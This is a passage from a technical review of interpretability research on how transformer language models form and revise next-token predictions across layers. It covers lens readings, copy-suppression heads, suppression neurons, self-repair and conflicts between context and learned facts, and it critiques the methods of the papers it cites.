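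The researchers also tried to trigger the switch directly. In one example, the model's final prediction was "artist" after two different words in the same passage, but it settled at layer 25 in the first case and at layer 40 in the second. When they copied the state after layer 25 in the first case into layer 26 in the second, "artist" settled at layer 26. Across 200 such pairs, states from the settling layer or later often had this effect, while states from earlier layers almost never did. However, copying a whole state also copies the lead that "artist" already has in it, and that lead alone could keep "artist" on top without any separate switch.

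The paper argues that these sharp transitions conflict with iterative inference, the view that each layer slightly improves one prediction. But a ranking can only change in jumps, even when the logits change gradually. If the logit of "toy" slowly rises past that of "ball", the two words swap places between one layer and the next.

The paper found that when GPT2-XL's first choice was wrong, its second choice was the actual next word 32 percent of the time if that second choice had settled at least seven layers before the end. If it settled only in the last layer, the figure was 17 percent. A second choice that settles early is therefore more likely to be a sensible alternative, although choices at every rank may simply settle sooner in easy passages.

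A word can be a strong candidate long before its rank settles. "Ball" might have been among the top three for twenty layers before it settled in second place. So the fact that first place settles before second does not show that the model chose the winner before assessing the runner-up, which would rule out a comparison between them.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Late layers keep changing the runners-up, so an experiment that deletes a layer and checks only the top word can miss part of what the layer did. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) therefore also measured the change in the whole output distribution. They deleted single layers from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and in a second experiment swapped neighbouring layers.

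The altered models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy on the top token without retraining. Changes to the first and last layers did the most damage. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model and left the probability spread thinly over the vocabulary. Swapping the last two layers did similar harm in some models, but GPT-2 largely kept its predictions. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

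Lad and colleagues hypothesize that there are four stages, based on this and other measurements on models from five families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Proposed stage | What the layers would do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join nearby tokens into words and names | Heads attend mostly to the last few tokens; early deletions do the most harm |
| Feature engineering | Work out what the words mean in context | Probes for word meaning are most accurate in the middle layers, while logit lens readings stay uncertain |
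| Prediction ensembling | Turn that meaning into likely next tokens | Readings grow more certain; neurons that strongly promote a few tokens appear |
| Residual sharpening | Remove what no longer helps the prediction | Neurons that lower particular tokens outnumber those that promote; MLP outputs grow larger |

Promoting neurons begin to appear around the middle of the network and are most common at about 85 percent of its depth. The logit lens reading approaches the final output fastest over the same stretch. To test whether these neurons work together, the researchers trained probes to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes that used a group of neurons did better than probes that used one, and some beat the model itself. This shows that the evidence for "-ing" is spread over many neurons, though the model may not combine it as the probe does. The probe's task is also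 easier than the model's, because it makes a single yes-or-no prediction rather than choosing among tens of thousands of tokens.

The stages are based on averages over a million tokens, which Lad and colleagues acknowledge can hide differences between kinds of token. The last stage also varies between models. In some Pythia models, the readings become less certain in the final layers, as if those layers were correcting an overconfident prediction.

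The swaps are the most informative evidence on whether the model weighs options, because a comparison has to come after the assessments it compares. If one middle layer assessed "Rome" and "Paris" and the next compared them, swapping the two layers should often spoil the choice, but on ordinary text it seldom does. This is evidence against a comparison that depends on the exact order of neighbouring layers. The model could still compare candidates across distant layers, or only when a hard prompt requires it.

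### Do the early layers guess?

Early layers may mainly assemble words and meanings, but Gupta and colleagues argue that the states of these layers also imply some prediction about the next token. They call their account "Guess-then-Refine". They applied existing tuned lenses to GPT2-XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using passages from English Wikipedia cut off at random points.

At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most common in the corpus more than 75 percent of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the model's final predictions. Tokens outside the thousand most common made up only about 10 percent of first-layer top tokens, but roughly 40 percent of final predictions. The final prediction differed from the first layer's top token about 80 percent of the time when that token was one of the ten most common, and nearly always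 when it was outside the thousand most common.

According to Gupta and colleagues, the model favors common words at this point because attention has gathered little context and the model hasn't yet reached the middle layers where it stores facts. Without information about the text, a common word is the best guess.

But the tuned lens, like the model, would favor common words when a state contains little information about the next word, so the guess could come from the lens rather than the model.

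One of the paper's replies is that the tuned lens gives each token about the same average probability as the final layer does, so it adds no extra weight to common words. But a lens that ignored its input could also pass this test. Another reply is that the same training produces far fewer common words at later layers, as one would expect if the lens falls back on common words only when a state contains little information.

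The retrained lens is another reply, but the retraining reduced only the weight of "the". The other nine tokens in the most common group kept their full weight, so the experiment can't account for the whole 75 percent figure.

The untrained logit lens does not show common words dominating the early layers. Most of its top tokens there come from outside the thousand most common. Gupta and colleagues answer that the logit lens fails at these depths, and that noise will mostly produce rare tokens because there are tens of thousands of them. This is a fair reason to distrust the logit lens here, but it leaves the tuned lens without independent support.

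The paper's figures suggest that the first layer's state carries some information about what comes next, most likely from the token just read. A lens that used only its constant would rank the same token first at every position. In Pythia, nearly a quarter of the first layer's top tokens came from outside the ten most common. When the top token was one of those ten, it matched the final answer about 20 percent of the time. Always answering "the" would probably match less often, since "the" makes up only 4 to 5 percent of the text.

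Still, calling "the" the model's guess implies that later layers start from it. One could test this by removing the direction for "the" from the early states and checking whether this changes the final answer more than removing a random direction does. The paper doesn't run this test. Its early-exit experiments, which stop at an intermediate layer and take the prediction there, use the same tuned lens. The replies don't establish that the guess is the model's own.

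### Function words, facts and multiple-choice answers

The same doubt applies to the comparison between kinds of word. Gupta and colleagues recorded the first layer at which the model's eventual answer reached the top of the tuned lens ranking. This was around layer 5 for determiners such as "the" and about layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives, in both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. They conclude that easy predictions need fewer layers. But if the lens ranks "the" first by default, it will match the model's answer early whenever that answer is "the". They also recorded when the answer reached the top for the last time and found a similar pattern, but a default "the" that stayed at the top would produce that pattern too.

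This problem affects factual answers less, because a lens is unlikely to produce "York" by default. For prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", the researchers kept the cases that the model answered correctly and traced each token of the answer separately. In Pythia 6.9B, single-token answers reached the top at about layer 15. In three-token answers, the first token reached the top at about layer 27, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12.

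Later tokens unsurprisingly emerge in earlier layers, since "City" is easy to predict after "New York". It is less obvious why the first token of a longer answer emerges later than a single-token answer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model may have to work out the rest of the answer before it can produce the first token. A simpler explanation is that the longer answers may just be more obscure, since tokenizers tend to give common names a single token and split rare ones. When the model recalled a wrong fact, multi-token answers did not need more layers than single-token ones.

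The layout of the prompt also affects how many layers an answer takes to settle. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, used the logit lens on questions about a set of documents, only one of which held the answer. When that document was in the middle of the set, the correct answer took more layers to settle in the top rank after first reaching it.

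The multiple-choice results come closest to what weighing options might look like. Gupta and colleagues gave the models four worked examples and then a question with a fixed set of answers, such as the letters A to D or "positive" and "negative". In roughly the first half of the network, the permitted answers rose into the top ranks. In the second half, they stayed there but changed order. Gupta and colleagues describe this as collecting the options and then reasoning between them.

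The patching experiment on Pythia supports the first phase, since the set of possible answers became fixed at about the depth where the lens showed the change. The two depths also matched in GPT2-XL and Llama 2 7B, but not in Llama 3 8B. In that model, the lens showed the change too late because lowercase letters and "neutral", which wasn't a permitted answer, held some of the top places.

The evidence for reasoning between the options is weaker. On the letter questions, Pythia's top choice kept switching, with a lean towards A in the middle layers. On the sentiment questions, "positive" ranked ahead on average until the last layer, whatever the text. These patterns could come from a default preference for one label that evidence from the text gradually corrects, or from a separate score for each option that never affects the others. A test for mutual inhibition between the letters would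 show whether their scores interact.

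## Attention heads and neurons that lower a candidate's score, from 2022

Geva and colleagues found little suppression outside the last few layers, but they examined only MLP layers. Some attention heads reliably lower the logit of a particular word. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found two such heads while studying how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the obvious wrong one is "John". Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model ranked the correct name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, and the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher on average.

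### How GPT-2 small chooses between two names

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads responsible. This method replaces what one component passes directly to another without changing its other effects. In the original run, they replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence with three unrelated names, then measured how much the lead of "Mary" over "John" changed.

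Doing this to any of three late heads sharply reduced the lead. These heads, called name movers, attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy whatever they attend to. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending to a single name, that name was among its five top-scoring output tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

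The name movers favour "Mary" because of signals from earlier layers. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has appeared before. Four others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name movers away from "John". A head's attention weights sum to one, so less weight on "John" leaves more for "Mary".

The two names therefore compete for attention before either reaches the logits, but the outcome depends narrowly on which name appears twice. When the researchers added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, Mary's average lead fell from 3.55 to 1.23 logits, and "John" came out ahead 23 percent of the time. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, "John" came out ahead only 0.4 percent of the time. If the model were assessing how well each person suited the sentence, another mention of Mary shouldn't have such a large effect, since John is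 still the one giving the drink.

Patching either of two other heads, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, both counted from zero) and L11H10, widened the lead. These heads attend to names as the name movers do, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Since they attend more to "Mary" than to "John", they reduce the lead of "Mary", the right answer. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they help the model "hedge", which would reduce the penalty for a confident mistake.

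### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied what L10H7 does on ordinary web text. They concluded that its main role is to lower words that the model is about to copy from earlier in the text. Their example is "All's fair in love and":

1. Components in earlier layers copy a word that has already appeared. Here they raise the logit of "love", so the logit lens shows "love" as a likely next word after "and".
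2. This prediction is part of what determines where L10H7 attends, and the head attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head adds a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct "war" more probable.

The evidence for steps 2 and 3 comes partly from the head's weights, which researchers can examine without running any text. For step 3, McDougall and colleagues took each token in the vocabulary and calculated what the head would add to every logit if it attended only to that token. For 84.7 percent of tokens, the token itself was among the ten that the head lowered most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, the figure was 78 percent for tokens that received substantial attention. The head often lowers closely related words too, so attention to "prisons" can lower "prison".

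For step 2, the researchers supplied the unembedding vector of one token as the current prediction and calculated how strongly the head would attend to each token in the vocabulary. For 95.7 percent of predicted tokens, the head would attend most strongly to the same token. The match was much weaker when the researchers replaced the predicted token's vector with the one the model uses for a token it has just read. This suggests that the head was not just matching identical words, which was possible because GPT-2 uses one matrix both to read tokens in and to score them at the end.

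Next, they tested how much of the head's behaviour these two steps account for. They removed everything the head does except copy suppression. The head could draw only on earlier tokens in the top 5 percent by predicted probability, and from each of these it could add only the part that lowers that token's own logit. They then measured the KL divergence from the model's normal output and compared it with the divergence after replacing the head's whole direct effect with its average:

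$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{only copy suppression kept}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{whole effect removed}}}$$

The result was 76.9 percent, and it rose to 88.1 percent in the hundredth of cases where removing the head changed the output most.

The share of L10H7's effect that is explained depends heavily on the method. It fell to 45 percent when the researchers measured the absolute change in prediction error instead of KL divergence. The original procedure also explained more than half the effect of many other late heads, though L10H7 scored highest. A stricter test let the head's attention depend only on how strongly the model predicted each word, and preserved just 25 percent of the effect. Grouping related words and fitting two extra numbers per token raised this to 61 percent. So there is good evidence that L10H7 lowers the scores of the words it attends to, but a word's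 predicted score only partly determines how much the head attends to it.

### Removing the copying heads

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the right name's lead dropped by only 5 percent, because later heads made up for most of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. Some of these later heads, called backup heads, started copying the name themselves.

Copy suppression explains another part of the repair. If nothing has raised the score of "Mary", the negative heads lower it less. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing what the negative heads receive from the name movers with the corresponding signal from a sentence about unrelated people. Normally, the negative heads attend more to "Mary" than to "John". After the replacement, the difference in attention weight was only 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10, so the extra attention to "Mary"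 had come almost entirely from the name movers raising its score.

To measure this effect's share of the repair, the researchers ablated the name movers and recorded the change in each later head's contribution to the right name's lead. The two negative heads accounted for 39 percent of the total change. The backup heads did the opposite, attending more to "Mary" once the name movers no longer copied it.

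Self-repair can result from simple arithmetic, even when it looks like a safety mechanism. If an early head adds 1.0 to the logit of "Mary" and a later head subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the early head lowers the logit by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found this pattern in individual MLP neurons as well. When they ablated one late head in Llama-7B, a single neuron in the final MLP layer made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in more than 40 percent of the cases they examined.

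Part of the repair comes from the rescaling before the readout, rather than from other heads or neurons. Removing a head usually makes the final vector shorter, so the rescaling divides by a smaller number and amplifies the remaining logits. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the number as a rough guide. They also found that repair varies widely from token to token and sometimes overshoots, leaving the right answer with a higher logit than before the head was removed. They first assumed that models were built to repair themselves, but came to suspect that many cases are side effects of putting a network into a state it would never normally reach.

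Ablating a copying head can understate its contribution even when no backup head compensates, because ablation also removes some of the suppression that the head's output triggers.

### Suppression neurons

Some neurons in the MLP layers also lower candidates' scores. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found them by using direct logit attribution to calculate each neuron's effect on every token in the vocabulary. For most neurons, these effects roughly form a bell curve, but for some, nearly all are close to zero and a few are very large (high kurtosis). A neuron of this second kind is a prediction neuron if the large effects are positive and a suppression neuron if they are negative. For example, one neuron raises the scores of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years, and another lowers the scores of tokens that contain an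 opening bracket.

Gurnee and colleagues classified the neurons in five copies of GPT-2 medium, each trained from different random starting weights. In all five, prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network, and suppression neurons become much more common near the very end, a pattern Lad and colleagues also reported. The pattern was largely the same in five Pythia models with between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Gurnee and colleagues therefore amended Geva and colleagues' account, proposing that late MLP layers build predictions by both promoting and suppressing tokens.

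Suppression neurons were active far more often when the next token belonged to the set they lower, such as years, although one might expect them to be active when such a token would be out of place. Gurnee and colleagues infer that these neurons become active when a token from the set is plausible but not certain. On their account, the many neurons that raise and lower years make partly independent errors, so their sum gives a better estimate than any one of them.

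This resembles copy suppression, since a year-lowering neuron tends to be active when a year is already a strong candidate. But the researchers compared the neurons' activity with the token that actually came next, and they didn't trace what in the residual stream activated the neurons. When a year is plausible, some other word usually is too, so the finding doesn't rule out that the neuron responds to that other word.

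### Evidence from other models

McDougall and colleagues found signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 medium and, more weakly, in Pythia models. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues traced the heads that perform the naming task in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and found copy-suppression heads that help the model answer correctly. Both names are already strong candidates when these heads act, and the heads lower the score of the one that appears more often, which is the wrong one. The same kind of head can therefore help or hurt the right answer, depending on which name it attends to.

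Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, examined how this arrangement develops during training. Early on, Pythia models go through a phase in which they score "John", the repeated name, above the correct one, even while their predictions of ordinary text keep improving. At the low point, the 160-million-parameter model scored the correct name higher only 32 percent of the time.

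Copying heads were part of the cause. The researchers selected heads that seemed harmful and replaced their outputs with an average from sentences without a repeated name. This improved the right name's position relative to the wrong one in every model. When they changed the name that the heads copied from the first mention of "John", the heads raised the score of the substituted name instead.

The head that later lowers the score of "John" the most was almost inactive at this point. In the 160-million-parameter model, it put less than 1 percent of its attention on the second "John". A thousand training steps later it put 85 percent there, and by the end of training 93 percent. To test whether this head's development could explain the recovery, Dahiya and Blondin copied its fully trained weights into the low-point version of the model and changed nothing else.

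| Pythia model | Lead of the right name at the low point (logits) | Lead after the transplant (logits) | Share of the total later improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | −0.75 | +0.85 | 35% |
| 410 million parameters | −0.70 | +1.88 | 68% |
| 1 billion parameters | −0.54 | +0.98 | 41% |

Transplanting one head's weights was enough to reverse the average preference in all three models. Other components also contribute, since the fully trained models still chose the right name 78 to 99 percent of the time when the researchers replaced the head's output with an average. The transplant shows that the head effectively lowers the score of "John", but not whether it responds to the model's prediction of "John" or just to the repetition in the text. Two GPT-2 models and OLMo-1B went through related reversals during training, though the researchers don't claim that the same circuit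 was responsible.

Suppression neurons also appear in more recent models. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) presents case studies of prediction and suppression neurons in the last layers of OLMo-7B. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) looks for them in models that pass a text through the same block of layers several times. In most of these models, the neurons tend to be in the final layers, which run only once. In Ouro, they also occur inside the repeated block, so the first layers of the next pass have to convert the model's internal state back from something close to a list of next words. These results fit with late suppression being common, but they come from models far smaller than today's leading models.

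### Correcting a candidate or competing with it

Under mutual inhibition, more support for "Mary" would cause some later component to lower the score of "John". In copy suppression, more support for "Mary" instead makes L10H7 attend more to "Mary" and lower that name's score. This is a form of self-damping, because a leading candidate loses some of its lead without being suppressed by a rival. The head's attention weights sum to one, so the extra attention has to come from other positions in the text, possibly including those of "John". If anything, then, support for one name may protect the other from this head.

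Rushing and Nanda found an example of self-damping in GPT-2 medium. They tripled one head's output and added it back to the head's input vector. The head then raised the correct next token's score by less, though no other candidate was involved.

One reason training may produce components that push down a leading candidate is that they correct overconfidence. Training penalises a model by $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose the model raises its top candidate from 98 to 99 percent and shrinks every other token's probability in proportion. If the candidate is right, the penalty falls by about 0.01. If it's wrong, the true next token's probability has halved and the penalty rises by about 0.69. The extra confidence lowers the average penalty only if the candidate is right more than about 98.6 percent of the time, so a component that trims very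 confident predictions can be useful even if it often acts against the right answer.

McDougall and colleagues' measurements partly support this. Most heads in GPT-2 small concentrate the probability on fewer tokens, but L10H7 spreads it out more than any other head. The researchers also compared the model's probabilities with how often it was right, and reported that L10H7 reduces overconfidence while most heads increase it. However, they also write that removing the head's direct effect makes the model underconfident, as you would expect if the head raised confidence. The two statements can't both be right, so the calibration evidence is weaker than the evidence that the head spreads out the probabilities.

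The model can also reduce its confidence without targeting any particular candidate. Gurnee and colleagues found entropy neurons, which add a large vector that barely changes any logit directly but makes the final state longer, so the final rescaling shrinks all the logits together. In the earlier example with three tokens, halving the logits from 2.0, 1.5 and 0 would cut A's probability from 0.574 to 0.466 and leave the order unchanged. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes another group of neurons that move the output towards each token's general frequency in text. Mechanisms like these could correct excess confidence. Copy suppression is more specific, because it can change which word comes first. However, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, report that entropy neurons also suppress copying from the text in a range of language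 models.

McDougall and colleagues also consider a second explanation, that the heads correct crude copying. A word that has appeared once in a text is often more likely to appear again, so early components may learn to copy such words too freely, and later heads may learn to undo the excess. This would prevent mistakes like "All's fair in love and love." McDougall and colleagues suggested checking whether negative heads form as copying emerges. Dahiya and Blondin found that in the three Pythia models they studied most closely, copying was already doing harm before the suppressing head became active. This fits the explanation, but they caution that the order could also come from the training data.

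Their figures are also evidence that overconfidence isn't the whole explanation. At the low point, the 160-million-parameter model gave "John" an average probability of 2.4 percent, against 1.2 percent for "Mary". The model ranked the names wrongly but with little confidence, and the transplanted head still corrected the ranking.

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes small models trained to sort lists, in which one head copies a token and another lowers that token's score. The two heads run in parallel in the same layer, so the second can't respond to the first one's output. The paper suggests that the second head slightly adjusts what the copying head does. Training can therefore produce opposing heads even where neither reacts to the other, so finding such a pair isn't enough to show error correction or competition.

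The Pythia heads that Tigges and colleagues describe come closest of these examples to choosing between candidates, because both names already have high scores when the heads act, and the heads lower only one of them. But they lower the name that the text repeats most, so they could lower the score for "John" in the same way however well or badly "Mary" fitted the sentence.

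## Cases in which two answers conflict, from 2023

In the naming task, both candidates come from the sentence. A different conflict arises when the text supports one answer and the model's training supports another. Weighing the options would then include judging which source is more reliable. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) created this conflict with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Copying from the first sentence gives "Google", and recalling the fact gives "Apple".

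### A known fact against a stated falsehood

Ortu and colleagues made 10,000 such prompts from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs facts with plausible false alternatives. GPT-2 small scored the false answer above the true one 96 percent of the time, and the larger Pythia 6.9B did so 70 percent of the time.

In the logit lens readings, the logits for both answers rise through GPT-2 small, from below 1 in the early layers to about 15 at the end, and "Google" pulls ahead after the fifth layer. Attention heads contribute more to its lead than MLP layers do, and the most important heads attend to "Google" in the first sentence and copy it.

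Heads L10H7 and L11H10, the same negative heads that lower "Mary" in the naming task, supply about 70 percent of what attention heads contribute in favour of the true answer, "Apple". Both attend to "Google" and lower its logit, by 1.13 and 1.05 on average, more than any other head in the model does. Neither does much to raise "Apple", as one would expect from copy suppression.

Ortu and colleagues tested this with two interventions. Ablating both heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.13 to 0.65 percent. Multiplying the heads' attention weight on "Google" by five raised the share from 4 to 50 percent. In Pythia 6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the share from 30 to 50 percent.

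The 50 percent figures show how much these heads could change the answer if they were far stronger than they are. The researchers tried factors of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and kept the one that gave the most true answers. They also applied the factor after the step that makes a head's weights sum to one, so a factor of 5 would turn a weight of 0.4 into 2.0, which no head can produce by itself. The ablation is a better guide to what the heads normally do, and it changed the outcome in about 3.5 percent of cases.

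The true answer also won more often when the two answers were similar in meaning. In Pythia 6.9B, it won almost 45 percent of the time for the most similar pairs. Ortu and colleagues describe this as confusion between similar words. One possible cause is that similar words tend to have similar unembedding columns, so a head that copies "Google" also raises the score of "Apple" and adds less to the gap between them.

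### Other prompts and a newer model

In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments and found a flaw in the data. The prompts were supposed to cover only facts that the model knew, but GPT-2 small could complete just 5,179 of its 10,000 sentences correctly without the false statement. After removing the other sentences, they reproduced the main results in both models, including the role of the suppressing heads.

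However, the results depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When the second sentence became a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"), GPT-2 small gave the true answer 50 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the original wording. Rephrasing the prompt had about as much effect as boosting the two heads. The repeated sentence had apparently been a strong cue to copy.

Boosting the heads fivefold on these question prompts cut the number of false answers from 2,171 to 175, but raised the number of true answers only from 2,158 to 2,751. In more than 1,300 cases, the model's top choice became a third word. The heads lower the score of "Google", and the next-highest word becomes the top choice, whether or not it is "Apple". A component that selected between the two companies should not produce a third word so often, although a fivefold boost could also disrupt a real comparison.

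The results also depended on the topic of the prompt. More than half of the original prompts were about cars or computers, and most of those mentioned products whose names begin with the maker's, such as "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007". The true answer is already in the text of these prompts, so the model could copy it without recalling anything. Boosting the two heads made true answers the majority only for cars, computers, and internet and telecoms. The boost had even less effect on a second dataset with other topics, though only 228 prompts remained after filtering.

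Dotsinski and colleagues then tried Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model of about the same size as Pythia 6.9B. Its readings showed almost no support for either answer in the first 15 layers, and the last layer alone contributed about half of each answer's final logit. Only one head stood out for raising the false answer. Switching it off increased the share of true answers from 15 to 22 percent, and so did multiplying by five the attention of the two heads that most favoured the true answer.

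They attribute this either to the logit lens missing the important heads or to this model spreading the work over many components. Backup heads might also have compensated for the head that was switched off, but this would not explain why boosting the other two did so little. The causal evidence for a few decisive suppressing heads therefore comes from two older models and mainly one style of prompt.

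### False examples in the prompt

A prompt can also mislead a model by giving it wrong examples to imitate. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, followed by a new case. In the misleading prompts, they swapped the labels consistently, for example by labelling every positive review negative. They tested 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters on 14 datasets, and corrected their accuracy measure for a model's general bias towards certain labels.

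With 40 examples, the swapped labels lowered the accuracy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, by 28 percentage points. The errors were systematic, since on tasks with more than two labels GPT-J chose the swapped label about twice as often after 40 false examples as it did at the start.

Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to track accuracy across layers. Accuracy was similar with true and false examples at first, then kept rising with true examples and fell with false ones. In GPT-J, this split occurred between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets. Readings taken after layer 16 of GPT-J were more accurate than the model's final output on all but one dataset. The paper calls this overthinking.

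The paper also describes these readings as the result of zeroing the later layers, but this only restates how the logit lens works, so it isn't independent evidence. A more informative test zeroed only the late attention heads and left the late MLP layers running. The table shows accuracy with false examples, averaged over the datasets. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5.

| Model | Full model | Late attention heads off | Late MLP layers off | All late layers off |
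|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 47.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |

In GPT-J, removing the late heads recovered 10 points, while removing the late MLP layers recovered almost nothing, so the heads caused much of the damage. Removing the late heads helped less in GPT2-XL and did not help in GPT-NeoX.

The researchers then searched for late heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class and make those labels more likely. Removing five of them, about 1 percent of all heads, reduced the accuracy gap between true and false examples by an average of 38.9 percent and had a negligible effect when the examples were true.

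These interventions support the claim that copying in late layers overturns more accurate predictions from earlier layers. They do not show that anything suppresses the right label, since copying heads could change the prediction just by raising the score of the wrong one. The claim that the model "knows" the right answer partway through is also too strong for individual cases, because GPT-J's average accuracy at layer 16 was only 47.7 percent.

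### Springfield or Chicago

Both conflicting answers can also come from what the model has learned. The capital of Illinois is Springfield, but Chicago is far better known. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) asked whether such a tempting wrong answer leads at first and then loses to the right one. They tested 18 language models from six families, ranging from a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 405 billion.

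Some of their items had a tempting wrong answer and others did not.

| Task | Tempting items | Other items | Example of a tempting item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 42 | 20 | Illinois: Springfield, not Chicago |
| Animal categories | 6 | 13 | Whale: mammal, not fish |
| Gender bias | 40 | 40 | A carpenter who is somebody's grandmother: woman, not man |
| Syllogisms | 48 | 144 | A logically valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion: valid, not invalid |

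The questions about capital cities had two forms, one open-ended and one that listed both cities as options. One item without a tempting wrong answer paired Paris, the capital of France, with Marseilles.

At each layer $\ell$, the researchers used the logit lens to calculate the log-odds of the right answer against the wrong one:

$$\Delta_{\ell} = \log p_{\ell}(\text{right}) - \log p_{\ell}(\text{wrong})$$

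They then calculated two measures for each item. The change-of-mind score compares the layer that most favours the wrong answer with the final layer. If $m$ is the lowest value of $\Delta_{\ell}$ and $L$ is the last layer, then

$$\text{CoM} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } m \ge 0 \\ \min(0, \Delta_L) - m & \text{if } m < 0 \end{cases}$$

The following invented values show how it works.

| Lowest log-odds | Final log-odds | Final winner | Change-of-mind score |
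|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | +3.0 | Springfield | 0 |
| −2.0 | +1.0 | Springfield | 2.0 |
| −2.0 | −0.5 | Chicago | 1.5 |
| −2.0 | −2.0 | Chicago | 0 |

The score doesn't reflect the size of Springfield's final lead. It can also be positive when Chicago still wins, as in the third row, so a high average doesn't mean that the right answer usually won.

The other measure, time to decision, is the earliest layer after which the right answer stays ahead:

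$$\text{TTD} = \min\{\ell : \Delta_k \ge 0 \text{ for all } k \ge \ell\}$$

If the right answer never takes a lasting lead, the value is $L$. (The formula printed in the paper has a maximum instead of a minimum. This would always give the last layer, so it appears to be a mistake.)

Both measures were generally higher for items with a tempting wrong answer, except that change-of-mind scores were not higher for gender bias and syllogisms. In those tasks, the right answer still tended to take longer to gain a lasting lead.

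The exceptions suggest that part of the result may simply reflect word frequency. Chicago appears in text much more often than Springfield, whereas in the pair without a tempting answer, Paris is both the capital and the more common name. Chicago's early lead could therefore come from a general preference for common words, which Gupta and colleagues saw in early tuned lens readings. In the gender and syllogism tasks, where the early lead for the tempting answer did not grow, the same two words serve as right and wrong answers in both sets of items, so word frequency should largely cancel out. The longer time to decision is harder to explain this way.

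Model size also affected the pattern. In the capital cities task, GPT-2 ranked the tempting city above the right one at every layer, while Llama 3.1 405B ranked the right one higher throughout. OLMo 2 13B, a mid-sized model, ranked the tempting city higher at first, then the right one. Mid-sized models generally had higher change-of-mind scores, even on items without a tempting answer. In the largest models, the right answer took the lead earlier, and the tempting answer delayed it less.

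Hu and colleagues then compared the models with people. In their own experiments, 56 people typed the capitals from memory and 41 chose between two cities. For the animals, they used an earlier experiment in which 108 people moved a computer mouse towards the right category, and its path showed how far they drifted towards the wrong one. They also had people's accuracy and response times for the syllogisms, but no human data for the gender task.

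The comparison tested whether readings from all the layers predict human difficulty better than the final output does. A baseline regression predicted people's accuracy, response times and other behaviour from four properties of the final layer, such as its uncertainty and the rank of the right answer. A second regression added one measure of how the language model's prediction changed across the layers. The researchers compared how well the two regressions accounted for the data using Bayes factors. The added measure often improved the fit, including when the baseline used a middle layer instead of the last one.

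Adding the change-of-mind score or the time to decision helped predict human behaviour in many cases. Other measures also helped, such as total uncertainty over all layers and the layer at which confidence rose fastest. However, many combinations of model, measure and human behaviour showed almost no relationship. Larger models were better at predicting human behaviour on syllogisms and on the choice between two cities, but worse on the animal categories. A test with two image classifiers gave broadly similar results.

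All the evidence about the models comes from lens readings. Hu and colleagues checked some models with the tuned lens and found similar patterns, but they didn't intervene in any model. The same items may be difficult for people and models because both have encountered "Chicago" more often than "Springfield". This could produce the correlations without any shared process for comparing the cities. Also, two curves crossing doesn't by itself show that one answer inhibits the other.

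### Answers already on a list

Sometimes the competing answers are all correct. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. For China, Llama gave Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. After it wrote "Beijing", that name was still a correct answer to the question, but repeating it would have been a mistake.

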